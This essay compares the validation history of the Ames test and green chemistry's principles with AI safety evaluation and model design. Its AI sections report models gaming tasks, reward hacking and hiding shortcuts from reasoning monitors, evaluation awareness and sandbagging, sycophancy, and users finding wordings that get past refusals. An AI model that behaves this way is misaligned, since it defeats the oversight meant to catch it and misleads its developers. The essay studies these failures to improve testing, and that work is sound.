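In 1974, nobody had set a standard for how accurate a test had to be before anyone recommended it as a basis for legislation. The geneticist Frederick de Serres raised the question at a meeting that year, asking whether a test would be good enough if it was positive for 85% of carcinogens and 10% of non-carcinogens.

The answer depends on how common carcinogens are, as well as on the two percentages. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 chemicals are carcinogens. The test gives a positive result for 85 of them. It also gives a positive result for 10% of the 900 non-carcinogens, which is 90 false alarms. Fewer than half of the 175 positive results are therefore correct.

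Let p be the share of chemicals that are carcinogens, s the share of carcinogens that test positive, and f the share of non-carcinogens that test positive. The share of positive results that are correct is then (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p)). De Serres's test has s = 0.85 and f = 0.10, and its results for 1,000 chemicals depend heavily on p.

| Carcinogens among 1,000 chemicals | Correct positives | False alarms | Carcinogens missed | Share of positives that are correct |
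|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 425 | 50 | 75 | 89% |
| 100 | 85 | 90 | 15 | 49% |
| 20 | 17 | 98 | 3 | 15% |

In the ICI study, which had nearly equal numbers of carcinogens and non-carcinogens, 53 of the Ames test's 57 positives (93%) were correct. If only one in ten chemicals had been a carcinogen, the same error rates would have lowered that figure to about 61%. Validation studies tend to include many carcinogens because researchers need enough of them to test. This makes a positive result look more trustworthy than it would be among ordinary commercial chemicals.

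Whether de Serres's test is good enough depends on what happens after a positive result. If every positive leads to a rodent study, 1,000 Ames tests and 175 rodent studies would cost about $26 million at 1970s prices. Testing all 1,000 chemicals in rodents would cost $150 million. Using the Ames test first would still identify 85 of the 100 carcinogens, provided the rodent studies are right. But if a regulator bans every chemical that tests positive, the public loses 90 harmless chemicals along with the 85 carcinogens.

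The case of the flame retardant Tris shows how officials handled a positive result. Manufacturers were adding it to children's pyjamas, and according to Ames it made up 5 to 10% of their weight. Ames asked the chemist Arlene Blum to test it, and she told Distillations that it was one of the strongest mutagens they had seen. In 1976 a campaign group cited the bacterial results when it asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission for warning labels on the clothes. The commission banned their sale in April 1977, after receiving preliminary results from animal studies. Blum remembers the ban as a quick response to the paper she and Ames published in *Science*. The sequence suggests that the Ames test first prompted concern about Tris and that the animal studies contributed to the decision to ban the clothes.

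### The National Toxicology Program

In 1978 the US government moved the National Cancer Institute's animal testing to a new body, the National Toxicology Program. In its standard study, groups of 50 to 100 males and females of two rodent species received the chemical from about six weeks of age until they were two years old. The top dose was usually the largest that the animals could take without dying early, losing more than a tenth of their weight or showing obvious signs of poisoning. That dose was often hundreds of times what a person would encounter. Pathologists then compared their tumours with those in untreated animals.

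Between 1984 and 1986 the programme released rodent results for many chemicals that nobody had yet used to validate the quick tests. It had run mutation tests alongside the animal studies, without knowing the animal results. This removed a weakness of the earlier work, which had relied mainly on chemicals already well known.

Raymond Tennant and ten co-authors published a comparison of four tests in *Science*: the Ames test, a test for mutations in mouse cells, and two tests for chromosome damage in hamster cells. The Ames test agreed with the rodent studies on only 60 to 70% of the chemicals, whereas the 1975 paper had suggested about 90% and tossing a coin would give 50%. Some mutagens caused no tumours in rodents, and some carcinogens caused no mutations.

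All four tests gave repeatable results when laboratories received coded samples, but regulators were disappointed that the tests mostly agreed with one another. Many agencies had asked for one bacterial test and one mammalian test because they believed each would detect harmful chemicals the other missed. If both tests miss the same chemicals, the second adds cost but little information.

Other reviews had already found that the Ames test's accuracy varied widely. In the studies the international commission's committee reviewed, the test detected about 50 to 90% of carcinogens and correctly cleared 50 to 93% of non-carcinogens. The committee thought the choice of chemicals was one of many reasons for the spread. The EPA began a review of published results in 1979 and had trouble finding data on non-carcinogens, because scientists often do not publish negative results. Without such data, nobody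 can calculate a test's false-alarm rate.

Tennant said about ten years later that people had overreacted to the paper. He thought the Ames test identified carcinogens well and that none of the other tests did better. *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay* partly supports this view. It reports that a positive result is stronger evidence that a chemical causes cancer in rodents than a negative result is that it doesn't, and that there was no reliable way to assess the chemicals that tested negative.

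The rodent studies were also an imperfect benchmark. Scientists estimated that only 84% of known human carcinogens caused cancer in rodents. About half of all chemicals tested in rodents caused cancer, including many natural ones. Ames and his co-worker Lois Gold argued in 1990 that the very high doses explained this high proportion. Industry groups paid for some of the criticism of rodent tests, but that does not show that Ames and Gold were wrong about the doses. When the Ames test disagreed with the rodent studies, it may sometimes have been right about people.

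### Carcinogens that do not cause mutations

Some of the carcinogens that the Ames test missed do not damage DNA. DDE, which forms when the pesticide DDT breaks down, causes tumours in rodents without causing mutations. Improving the bacteria would not have helped the test detect DDE, because the test relies on the theory that cancer begins with a mutation. A rodent study does not need this theory, because researchers check the animals for tumours directly.

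Scientists came to recognise such carcinogens as a separate class largely because the Ames test had separated them from other carcinogens. As the class grew in importance during the 1980s, a negative result could no longer rule out that a chemical caused cancer, though a positive result still suggested that it might do so by damaging DNA.

The test may miss some other carcinogens for technical reasons. *Ames test study designs for nitrosamine mutagenicity testing* discusses the nitrosamines, a family that includes many carcinogens. In one early study, 9 of 18 nitrosamines that cause cancer in rodents gave negative results in two versions of the test. Researchers have suggested that the solvent, or the species that supplied the liver extract, may explain part of this. A different extract might allow the test to detect such chemicals, but it would not help with DDE.

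Despite these failures, regulators kept the Ames test as a standard first check for industrial chemicals, new drugs and impurities in medicines. They also began using it to help interpret rodent studies, which had once served to validate it. When a chemical causes both tumours in rats and mutations, regulators can infer that it works by damaging DNA, and take the risk to people more seriously. If it does not cause mutations, they may question whether the tumours matter for people unless they know of another mechanism.

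The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows how much can depend on which tests an agency relies on. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while in 2016 the EPA concluded that it was not likely to cause cancer at doses relevant to human health. Nearly all the Ames tests the two agencies considered were negative. The EPA gave most weight to the best-validated tests and to company studies that met its laboratory standards. The international agency used the published literature, which included positive results from tests on mammalian cells. The EPA's approach makes it less likely to be misled by a poor test, but it also leaves out kinds of damage that the approved tests were not designed to find.

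### What AI evaluations could predict

AI evaluators have not yet carried out a validation study on the scale of the chemical ones, and it is hard to see what benchmark they would use. The most direct benchmark would be actual harm, but severe harm from AI has been too rare to supply many cases, whereas geneticists had nearly two dozen human carcinogens and several hundred animal ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* considers how the model might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

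Controlled trials with people are the closest equivalent to a rodent study. Researchers can ask one group to attempt a laboratory task with an AI model's help and another group to attempt it without, then compare their success. Such trials are slow and expensive, but they come closer to the feared outcome than a written biology quiz does. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3*, notes that Google had an outside group run such a trial on Gemini 2.5 and did not share the results. If a developer published both quiz scores and trial results for several models, others could check whether the quiz scores predict the trial results.

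Evaluators could also make their own known positives by training a model to have a hidden fault and checking whether their tests detect it, much as a laboratory runs a known mutagen alongside an unknown chemical. But a fault planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. The early studies of the Ames test had a similar problem because they relied on familiar carcinogens.

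De Serres's arithmetic matters even more for tests that look for bad behaviour in everyday use. If a monitoring program flags 85% of an AI model's harmful actions and 10% of its harmless ones, and one action in 10,000 is harmful, it will raise more than 1,100 false alarms for each harmful action it catches. A monitor therefore needs either a far lower rate of false alarms than a chemical test does, or an easy-to-run second check to sort the flagged actions.

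Evaluators also have to test a model under the right conditions. A *Salmonella* test without liver extract misses chemicals that become dangerous only in the body. Similarly, an evaluation that gives a model no tools and little time may miss what the model could do for a skilled user. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on testing by outside groups and on elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform at its best.

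Sometimes a company releases a model before the relevant test exists. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control what it wrote in its reasoning. Nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

### When the system can respond to the test

Unlike a chemical tested on bacteria, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Google considers this possibility in its report on Gemini 4, which discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance as part of its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

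There is some evidence that a model's beliefs about oversight affect its behavior. *Why do models task game* examines task gaming, in which a model does what will earn a good score instead of what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and credit for partial success. This result concerns only one model, and gaming a task is much less serious than hiding a dangerous ability. But it means that changing what a model believes about a test can change the result, a problem that doesn't arise when testing chemicals.

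One response is to test for the abilities that deception would require. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, measures whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and reason its way around oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be able to deceive its developers once it is in use. Unlike watching for bad behaviour, this method does not depend on the model misbehaving while someone is looking.

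The argument is strongest for weak models. To fail the tests deliberately, a model would need to understand its situation and conceal what it was doing, the same abilities the tests measure. A low score could therefore mean that a model lacks these abilities or that it has enough of them to hide them. Developers can probably rule out the second possibility when earlier, slightly weaker versions also scored badly and showed no sign of failing deliberately, but this evidence becomes less reassuring as models improve.

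Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to check a stronger model's reasoning for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. They found that this could work far better than monitoring only the stronger model's actions and answers. They also warned that a model under enough training pressure learns to hide its intentions in its written reasoning.

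Google later reported an example from its own training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the passage of the safety report that Cheng quotes, the run was small and not part of any product. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

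Someone relying on the written reasoning could therefore have spotted about 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The hidden ones increased from about 11 to about 46, while the openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. On these figures, most of the 61% drop came from the model writing less about shortcuts, and a developer who counted the words would have wrongly concluded that training was fixing the problem.

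Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The drop in Google's run looks like the Ames test's fall from about 90% to between 60 and 70%, but the causes were different. The Ames test's figure fell because scientists tried it on a fairer selection of chemicals and learned how good it had always been. In Google's run, training changed the model so that reading its reasoning became less informative.

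The blogger thezvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turns this into a general rule that developers should never train a model on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour. The rule is sensible but may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a common penalty that keeps a model's output close to that of an earlier version. The penalty was not meant to discourage talk of cheating, but a model trained with it learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

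Chemical companies can change what they do in response to tests. When brominated Tris came under suspicion, manufacturers turned to a chlorinated version that Blum considered just as worrying. In the 1970s, commercial toxicology laboratories were also accused of widespread fraud, and the government introduced standards for how they kept and reported data. An AI company may likewise choose tests that make its model look good, and the model, unlike a chemical, may also adapt to the tests.

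### Using a test without trusting it too far

A field that has only a cheap test can still use it to decide what to examine more closely. The Ames test worked best this way, and an AI evaluation could too if a worrying score led to a slower trial or outside review. Using a good score as permission to release a model is much riskier, because a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one even for chemicals, and a model may have been able to influence its own result.

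Adding a test helps only if its errors differ from those of the tests already in use. Before adding a second test, field-builders should check whether it catches anything the first one misses. For AI, a second quiz on the same subject probably adds less than a trial with people or a comparison of a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

The inventor of a test should not be the only person who chooses the cases used to validate it. ICI coded its samples to hide their identities, and the National Toxicology Program ran its mutation tests before anyone knew the rodent results. AI evaluators could follow both examples by having an outside group prepare models with and without planted faults and keep secret which models have the faults.

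Deciding how much of a test to publish is harder for AI than it was for chemicals. Ames gained users and data by giving his bacteria to everyone, and sharing them didn't make any chemical better at passing the test. If AI evaluators publish all their questions, the questions may end up in the next model's training data, where they could help it pass, but nobody can check the evaluators' work if everything is secret. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some examples, and to have independent evaluators keep the rest private.

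Researchers are probably misusing their tests if they report how many dangerous cases the tests catch but not how many false alarms they raise. They should also worry if new tests do well only on the cases their inventors picked, or if scores keep improving while incidents in real use do not become rarer. In Google's training run, the warning came from comparing what the model wrote with what its solutions contained, and a developer who read only what it wrote would have missed the warning.

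## Changing how the discipline designs its products

A test can show that a product is dangerous, but it does not supply a safer one. When brominated Tris came under suspicion, manufacturers switched to a related chlorinated compound. Green chemists try to act earlier, while someone is still deciding what to make and how. *Chemists' Responsibility for the Health Impacts of Chemicals* (Maxim, 2017) quotes Anastas and Warner's definition of the field as the use of a set of principles to reduce or eliminate hazardous substances "in the design, manufacture and application of chemical products". The field's best-known measures, however, are about waste rather than hazard.

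### The twelve principles

*Understanding the Principles of Sustainable Chemistry* (Rothenberg, 2026), a textbook chapter for future entrepreneurs, sorts the principles into six themes. Sorting them by what a chemist has to do is simpler.

| Task | Principles, with their original numbers |
|---|---|
| Waste less | Prevent waste instead of cleaning it up (1). Get as much of the starting materials as possible into the product (2). Save energy by working at ordinary temperature and pressure (6). Avoid altering a molecule only to change it back later (8). Use catalysts, which speed up a reaction and survive it, in place of reagents that end up as waste (9). |
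| Choose safer substances | Pick routes that use and produce substances with little or no toxicity (3). Design products that still work but are less toxic (4). Do without solvents and other helper substances, or use harmless ones (5). Choose substances that are unlikely to cause leaks, explosions or fires (12). |
| Plan for a product's origin and end | Use renewable raw materials (7). Design products that break down into harmless substances after use (10). |
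| Watch the process | Monitor reactions as they run, so as to stop hazardous substances from forming (11). |

Only the third and fourth of green chemistry's twelve principles mention toxicity by name, and a chemist can follow most of the others without knowing any toxicology. One French researcher told Maxim that anyone working on catalysis "immediately respects one of the twelve principles", but added that green chemistry was about more than that.

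### Counting waste

Chemists traditionally judged a reaction by its yield, the amount of product obtained as a share of the maximum possible. A reaction can have a perfect yield and still produce a lot of waste, so in the early 1990s two chemists proposed other measures. Barry Trost of Stanford University introduced atom economy, the mass of the wanted product divided by the mass of all the reactants. Roger Sheldon, who had spent twenty years in industry, introduced the E-factor, the mass of waste per unit mass of product. *The E factor at 30* defines waste as everything except the desired product. Chemists can calculate atom economy from the equation for a reaction, while the E-factor is meant for a working process.

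Rothenberg works through the example of benzophenone, a chemical that helps start light-driven reactions. An older method makes it with chromium trioxide and sulphuric acid. Even if the reaction goes perfectly, making 547 grams of benzophenone takes 1,047 grams of reactants, which is an atom economy of 52%. Each kilogram of product comes with 0.72 kilograms of chromium sulphate and 0.20 kilograms of water, so the E-factor is about 0.91. In this ideal case, each measure can be calculated from the other, because atom economy equals 1 ÷ (1 + E), and 1 ÷ 1.91 is 52%. In a real factory, some material is lost, so the E-factor is higher.

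Sheldon's first estimates, published in 1992, ranged from about 0.1 kilograms of waste per kilogram of product in oil refining to between 25 and more than 100 in drug-making. Drugs usually take many steps to make, and each step adds waste. The figures drew attention to drug companies, but an industry that produces less waste per kilogram can still produce more in total. At those rates, making 10 million tonnes of a refinery product a year leaves a million tonnes of waste, while making 1,000 tonnes of a drug leaves perhaps 100,000. The E-factor also counts only waste from manufacturing, so oil refining gets the best score even though people burn most of what it produces.

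### Two routes to ibuprofen

The painkiller ibuprofen is a standard teaching example because chemists have made it in two very different ways. The British company Boots, which discovered it, used six steps starting from isobutylbenzene and acetic anhydride. Its chemists attached other substances to the molecule and later removed them. The process had an atom economy of about 40%.

BHC, a joint venture between Boots and Hoechst Celanese, developed the newer, three-step route. Using equal numbers of molecules of each reactant, it combines 134 grams of isobutylbenzene with 102 grams of acetic anhydride, then adds 2 grams of hydrogen, then 28 grams of carbon monoxide. These 266 grams of reactants can produce at most 206 grams of ibuprofen, so the atom economy is 206 ÷ 266, or 77%. The other 60 grams are acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. The plant recovers it, which raises the share of useful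 output to about 99%. At the older route's atom economy of 40%, the same 206 grams of ibuprofen would take about 515 grams of reactants and leave 309 grams of waste.

By this measure the newer route is much better, but it uses hydrogen fluoride, which is toxic and corrosive, as both catalyst and solvent. The plant recovers more than 99.9% of it, according to EPA's *Presidential Green Chemistry Challenge*, which lists the process as a 1997 winner. In *Professors Trost and Sheldon's Promotion of Catalytic Technologies, Atom Economy*, Mark Murphy (2023) counts six principles that the route follows and two that it breaks, less hazardous synthesis and inherently safer chemistry. Murphy conceived the route in 1984, so he has no reason to exaggerate its faults. He adds that hydrogen fluoride proved cheaper and better for the environment than the large amounts of aluminium chloride used in the older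 first step. However, the plant protects people by containing the hydrogen fluoride, which lowers the risk but leaves the substance just as hazardous.

Neither measure covers the finished product. Both routes make the same ibuprofen, and an equally efficient route to a nerve gas would score just as well. The measures also count a kilogram of water as equal to a kilogram of chromium sulphate. To address this, Sheldon suggested in 1992 multiplying the E-factor by an "unfriendliness quotient", with a value of 1 for table salt, perhaps 100 for chromium salts and 1,000 for lead or cadmium. On that scale, the 0.72 kilograms of chromium sulphate from the benzophenone reaction would count as much as 72 kilograms of salt. Sheldon admitted that the values were debatable. *The E factor 25 years on* recommends life cycle assessment as a supplement, because mass-based measures don't capture the waste's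 environmental effects.

### Why green chemists rarely study toxicity

The founders wanted chemists to learn which features of a molecule make it harmful and leave those features out. Chemists can study how a substance damages the body, compare the toxicity of related molecules, avoid groups of atoms known to cause trouble, or design a molecule that the body does not easily absorb. Computer models can also predict from a molecule's structure whether it would be positive in the Ames test, so a chemist can reject a candidate before making it. Like the test, these models would miss carcinogens that do not cause mutations, such as DDE.

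Few of the green chemists in Maxim's interviews did any of this. Only 7 of the 36 French researchers had ever worked with toxicologists or ecotoxicologists, who study harm to wildlife and ecosystems, and some of these collaborations were about water quality or cleaning up pollution rather than designing safer molecules. Only a minority of the Americans worked with toxicologists, and most of those who did belonged to teams close to the movement's founders. One French chemist who worked with nanoparticles, extremely small particles whose safety was in question, admitted that their group had not yet thought about the particles' toxicity.

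Most interviewees did not think toxicity was theirs to control. They said harm depends on how people use a substance, which is up to companies, regulators and consumers. Some compared themselves with Alfred Nobel, who could not decide what others did with dynamite, or with physicists whose discoveries led to both medical scanners and the atomic bomb.

The chemists also had little to gain from the work. One American chemist tried to collaborate with a toxicologist to get his substances tested, but the toxicologist wanted to do basic research, and the big funding agencies rarely pay for routine tests. The chemist also thought toxicologists found it easier to publish when a substance turned out to be toxic, whereas a green chemist hopes it won't be. Universities had not prepared either side to work together. David Constable, then director of the Green Chemistry Institute, said that major research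 universities were "ferociously antagonistic" to teaching chemists toxicology. Maxim calls this an academic lock-in, in which the people who award jobs, grants and prizes favour the kind of chemistry they were trained in.

Designing safer chemicals is also scientifically difficult. One chemist pointed out that the reactivity that makes a molecule useful often makes it toxic. Toxicity takes many forms, including cancer, infertility and hormone disruption, and a change that prevents one may not prevent another.

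The chemists were right that someone doing basic research often cannot foresee how others will use a discovery, but this is a weaker excuse when the researcher is replacing one substance with another for a known purpose. For example, chemists use salts called ionic liquids in place of toxic solvents, and some of these salts turned out to be toxic too, so nobody can call such a replacement safer without checking.

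Maxim hardly covered chemists in companies, who may pay more attention to toxicity because regulators require it, but the interviews are strong evidence about the movement's academic core. The Americans credited green chemistry with only one new field of research, the design of harmless molecules, and Maxim notes that they seldom mentioned it. The French named two other new developments: less toxic solvents that would meet European chemicals law, and new algorithms for applying the E-factor.

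### Whether the principles changed anything

Winterton (2016) argues in *Green chemistry* that the principles are worthy aims with little scientific force. "Green" has no objective definition in chemistry, so nobody can establish how green a reaction is, and the principles include no method for resolving conflicts between them. For example, a chemist may have to choose between an efficient process with toxic ingredients and a wasteful one with safer ingredients.

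Following a principle such as atom economy can even lead chemists to pick the worse process. Manufacturers can make ethylene glycol by reacting ethylene oxide with water. In theory every atom ends up in the product, an atom economy of 100%, but in practice about 10% of the ethylene oxide turns into by-products, which take energy to remove. A two-step method, whose second step has an atom economy of only 62%, produces a hundredth of those by-products and needs 30% less water and 20% less steam.

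Winterton also complains that the principles neglect scale. Wool is renewable and polyester is not, but replacing the output of one large polyester plant with wool would require pasture the size of Holland.

Winterton also found no evidence that the principles had made chemical production cleaner than it would otherwise have been. Waste per unit of output had long been falling, because waste costs money and regulators were getting stricter. Paint companies, for example, developed water-based paints in the 1980s. Few research papers compared a supposedly green product or process with the one it was meant to replace.

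Murphy, writing from inside industry, makes a similar historical argument that companies were already practising all twelve principles before anyone wrote them down. He has a stake in getting industrial chemists more credit, but the history of ibuprofen supports him. The newer plant opened in 1992, six years before Anastas and Warner published the principles. According to Rothenberg, Boots wanted a new process because its patent was about to expire and cheaper copies would flood the market.

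Advocates reply that the new measures changed how chemists think. Sheldon (2007), in *The E Factor*, concludes that the E-factor played a major role in drawing the attention of industry, especially drug companies, to waste. The EPA also estimated that winners of its green chemistry awards had together eliminated more than 940 million pounds of hazardous chemicals and solvents (*U.S. EPA Honors Green Chemistry*, Chemical Engineering, 2007).

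Neither reply fully answers Winterton. Sheldon was assessing his own invention, and the agency's total does not show what the winners would have done without green chemistry. The EPA's summaries of the 1997 entries, which included ibuprofen, came from the entrants, and the EPA said it had not verified their claims.

The more modest claim that green chemistry helped good practice to spread is easier to defend. Makers of bulk chemicals had used catalysts and avoided waste for decades, as both Trost and Sheldon acknowledged. Drug companies and university chemists mostly had not, and even Murphy credits Trost and Sheldon with spreading these practices to both groups. The evidence that chemicals became less toxic as a result is much weaker.

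Adoption still depends heavily on money. Rothenberg describes a colleague who invented a catalyst for making an ingredient of nylon without producing ammonium sulphate as waste. The chemical company BASF agreed that the process was more elegant but did not want it, because it already made ammonium sulphate to sell as fertiliser. The inventors sold the patent to DSM, which had no such business.

Manufacturers can keep using a hazardous substance even when replacing it would also cut waste. Phosgene, a gas that killed tens of thousands of people in the First World War, is still used to make common plastics. Chlorine makes up 72% of its weight, and none of it ends up in the plastic. Factories make phosgene on site and use it immediately, so there is never much of it to leak. They have not replaced it because it works very well and changing such a large process would be financially risky. Renewable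 raw materials are also still rare, supplying only 0.2% of the carbon in plastics in 2022.

### Design and testing in AI safety

AI developers also have to choose between designing out a hazard and looking for it afterwards, though none of these chemists makes this comparison with AI. Capability evaluations usually come late, when the company has paid to train the model and wants to release it, so acting on a bad result is expensive. Changes to training come earlier, but not all of them remove the hazard.

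Removing texts about dangerous viruses from the training data is the closest equivalent to green chemistry, because the model never learns what they contain. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is more like making phosgene on site, because the dangerous information is still in the model and the developer tries to control who can access it. Users sometimes find wordings that get past the refusals, and anyone with a copy of the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

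Filtering the data has its own weaknesses. A user may paste in the missing text, or the model may find it on the web. The same material may be useful to vaccine researchers, so removing it can make the model less useful to them. And filtering offers little protection against a model that pursues goals of its own, because nobody knows which texts to remove. Chemists can name groups of atoms that tend to damage DNA. AI researchers have no comparably reliable list of what makes a model deceptive, so they depend on testing even more than chemists do.

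The design method that spread most widely rewards models for answers that people prefer, which appeals even to companies that care little about safety. The newer ibuprofen process also succeeded because companies had reasons besides safety to adopt it. This is an advantage because a safety method protects people only if companies use it.

But popularity with companies and customers is not evidence that a method reduces severe hazards. People who rate answers can notice rudeness or obvious mistakes, but they cannot see what a model would do if it had more power or no sign that it was being watched. Their approval can also reward faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.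 In Google's training run of 2026, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts made the model's reasoning look better but left more of the shortcuts hidden.

A better product may also increase people's exposure to risk. Winterton observes that population growth and rising prosperity led people to buy more chemicals, which offset much of chemical companies' gains in efficiency. Similarly, if a model makes fewer everyday mistakes, companies will probably trust it with more important work, where a rare failure would do more damage.

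Many of the green chemists Maxim interviewed thought of toxicologists as people who check a substance once it exists. Safety evaluators at a frontier lab are in much the same position if they see a model only when it is nearly finished, and what they know about hazards will then have little influence on how the company trains the next one.

### Judging a claimed improvement

Anyone who says a design is safer should be able to name the hazard, explain how they measured it and say what they compared the design with. The newer ibuprofen route does very well compared with the Boots process if the hazard is waste and the measure is atom economy. If the hazard is a leak that could injure workers, the newer route's use of hydrogen fluoride is a disadvantage that atom economy doesn't measure. The change of route makes no difference to patients who take the tablets.

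Suppose an AI developer claims that filtering its training data has made a model less likely to help someone make a biological weapon. A controlled trial with people, using a version of the model that can search the web, would test this claim better than a biology quiz, where a low score shows only that the model has learned less biology. The trial should compare the filtered model with the one the company would otherwise have released, including its trained refusals, because a comparison with a model that has no safeguards would make the filtering look more useful than it is.

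Evaluators should also look for harm that has moved elsewhere. Ionic liquids replaced toxic solvents but had toxic effects of their own, and a model whose output no longer mentions cheating may still cheat. Ideally, evaluators choose these extra checks before seeing the results, and someone other than the designer carries them out.

Working on design makes most sense when researchers know what causes a hazard and can remove it without ruining the product. Until they know the cause, they will learn more from testing and from basic research into how the harm arises. A field has probably begun to neglect its original hazard if its members call their work safe because of the method they used, or if they report only measures that also save money or please customers. In green chemistry, a simple check would have been to count the researchers who had tested the toxicity of what they made.

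## Giving regulators a reason to need the field

The newer ibuprofen process had commercial advantages, so even a company with no interest in pollution might have adopted it. A safety measure that only costs money needs outside support, usually from government. Genetic toxicologists obtained agency rules and a law that gave companies and officials a reason to use their tests. American green chemists relied mainly on grants, prizes and persuasion, which companies could ignore.

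### From expert committees to an act of Congress

In 1950 Lederberg wanted the National Research Council to look into chemical mutagens, but nothing happened. Twenty years later two of its boards took up the subject. One of them, the Drug Research Board, agreed to help the information centre at Oak Ridge get money from federal agencies and worked with the EMS on training for drug companies. About twenty senior people from companies and agencies attended a symposium at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1970, and the organisers of a three-day conference in Washington that autumn expected more than 600.

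Frickel has little doubt that this support raised the geneticists' credibility with agencies and companies, though he admits the effect would be hard to measure. The endorsement was less independent than it looked, because two EMS councillors sat on the council's subcommittee on mutagenicity and several other EMS members belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, the council's parent body.

Three EMS members testified at Senator Ribicoff's April 1971 hearings on "Chemicals and the Future of Man". They argued that laboratories kept finding mutagens while no federal rule required anyone to look for them. Samuel Epstein told the senators that within the past eighteen months three expert committees had unanimously recommended compulsory mutagenicity tests for food additives and pesticides, and that no agency had acted.

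Ribicoff then asked the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture whether current food safety standards were adequate, and asked the EMS to assess their replies. Hollaender appointed six people to do it. The EMS was little more than two years old, and the job was awkward because the society was also seeking money from federal agencies. At about the same time, a new FDA laboratory, the National Center for Toxicological Research, asked Hollaender to nominate scientific advisers. Four EMS members served on the committee that wrote its first report on how to test for mutations.

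In 1972 the FDA and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences both committed large sums to the information centre, which had until then relied on small contributions from year to year. By 1977 the institute was paying $190,000 a year. The institute had its own reason to support the field, since it had made the new mutagenicity tests the main part of its case to Congress for a bigger budget.

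The EPA needed the geneticists too. It wanted authority over industrial chemicals, and a bill to grant it, which later became the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), reached Congress in 1971. Epstein had helped draft the original version. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, told a sceptical audience of toxicologists that the data on mutagens were grossly inadequate and that their science could fill the gap. In Frickel's reading, Ruckelshaus was using mutagens as a wedge issue to win support for the bill and the EPA's powers.

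Congress could sensibly require only what laboratories could do. The EMS's seventeen-member committee, known as Committee 17, compared the available tests by speed and cost in a 1975 report in *Science*. They ranged from bacterial tests that took days to mouse tests that took months. The committee wanted scientists to develop and validate better tests, and more people to be trained to run them.

The committee was asking for regulation and for the research and training that regulation would make necessary. Although a critic could call this self-serving, a testing rule would have achieved little without people to do the tests. Marvin Legator was already complaining of a critical shortage of them, and he knew of no centre that offered formal instruction.

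Congress passed the Act in October 1976. During the debates, its supporters cited the quick tests as evidence that companies could at least screen the tens of thousands of chemicals on the market. The geneticists had therefore supplied both a reason for the law and an argument that it could work. Congress was also reacting to PCBs, long-lasting industrial chemicals that had turned up in fish and in people, and the Act singled these out for a ban.

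### What the Act required

Frickel writes that the Act created a formal market for the geneticists' knowledge. Two years later the EPA released standard protocols for mutagenicity tests, so a company could buy a test from any competent laboratory and know that officials would accept the method. A growing number of private laboratories began doing this testing. To decide which tests to rely on, the EPA also reviewed the published results for 23 of them and narrowed the list to the few with enough evidence behind them.

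The Toxic Substances Control Act made it hard for the EPA to require tests. A company had to notify the agency at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical and hand over any test results it had, but it did not have to do any tests. The Act named mutation among the effects for which the EPA could set testing standards, but the agency had to write a formal rule before it could demand a test. To write the rule, it had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make a lot of it and many people would be exposed. Without test results, the agency often had little evidence for such a finding. Trade associations also blocked its attempt to require specific tests for most commercial chemicals, so it could only offer guidance.

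In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of companies' notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals in use when its reviews began. Banning a chemical was even harder. In 1991 a federal court threw out most of the agency's ban on asbestos, a proven human carcinogen, partly because the EPA had not shown it had chosen the least burdensome remedy.

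The steadiest American demand for mutagenicity tests therefore probably came from the rules for drugs and pesticides. A company needs the government's approval to sell either, so an agency can withhold approval until it gets the test results it wants. Europe later extended a similar principle to ordinary chemicals. Under REACH, a European Union law adopted in 2006, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must generally supply the result of a bacterial mutation test.

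American regulators also gave companies a reason to care about the results of mutation tests. In 2005 the EPA added an extra margin of safety for children to its assessments of carcinogens that cause mutations. A positive test could then change how strictly the agency treated a chemical already known to cause cancer.

Congress fixed some of the Act's faults in 2016. The EPA must now decide on each new chemical before a company can start making it, and it can order tests without first writing a rule. It must ignore costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable, and it has to review the chemicals already on the market. It can charge companies fees to cover part of the expense. Congress still did not require a minimum set of tests for every new chemical.

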